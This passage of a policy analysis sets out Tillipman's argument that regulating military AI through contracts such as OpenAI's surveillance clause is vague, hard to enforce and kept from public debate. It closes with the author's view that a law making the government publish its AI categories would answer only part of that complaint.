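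Tillipman's more basic complaint is that the United States has begun to regulate military AI through contracts, which bind only their signatories and get no public debate. Her main example is OpenAI's surveillance clause, which followed a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees rather than a legal review. OpenAI's chief executive announced the clause on social media.

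Tillipman also doubts that the clause would prevent much. The clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and in practice the government interprets those laws first. It forbids only surveillance that is "intentionally" domestic, so it may not cover information about Americans that the model finds while doing something else. OpenAI says that its contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, even if they later change, but Tillipman points out that nobody can assess that promise without the full text.

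Enforcement would come late in any case. Under ordinary procurement rules, a company that thinks the government has broken a contract must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. Many of these deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules and provide only the remedies the parties negotiated. Ending the contract wouldn't undo past misuse, and it may not be possible. The Washington Post reported that the administration would use its legal powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement.

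Tillipman thinks OpenAI's technical safeguards may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because they could block a forbidden use as it happens. But she sees an unresolved conflict between filters that block requests and a contract that allows all lawful ones. She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions.

The most detailed public account of a state AI configuration so far came from a dispute over Anthropic's two contractual exclusions, not from Congress. Tillipman's argument is strongest as a reason not to rely on another such dispute for disclosure.

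A law requiring the government to publish its AI categories would answer part of her complaint, because it would apply to every supplier and would not depend on a company's wish to defend itself. But publication alone would not settle what the words mean. An entry reading "no domestic surveillance" would leave the public about as uncertain as OpenAI's clause does, unless officials also explained whether the ban covers an American's messages that a model reads while analysing a foreigner's.
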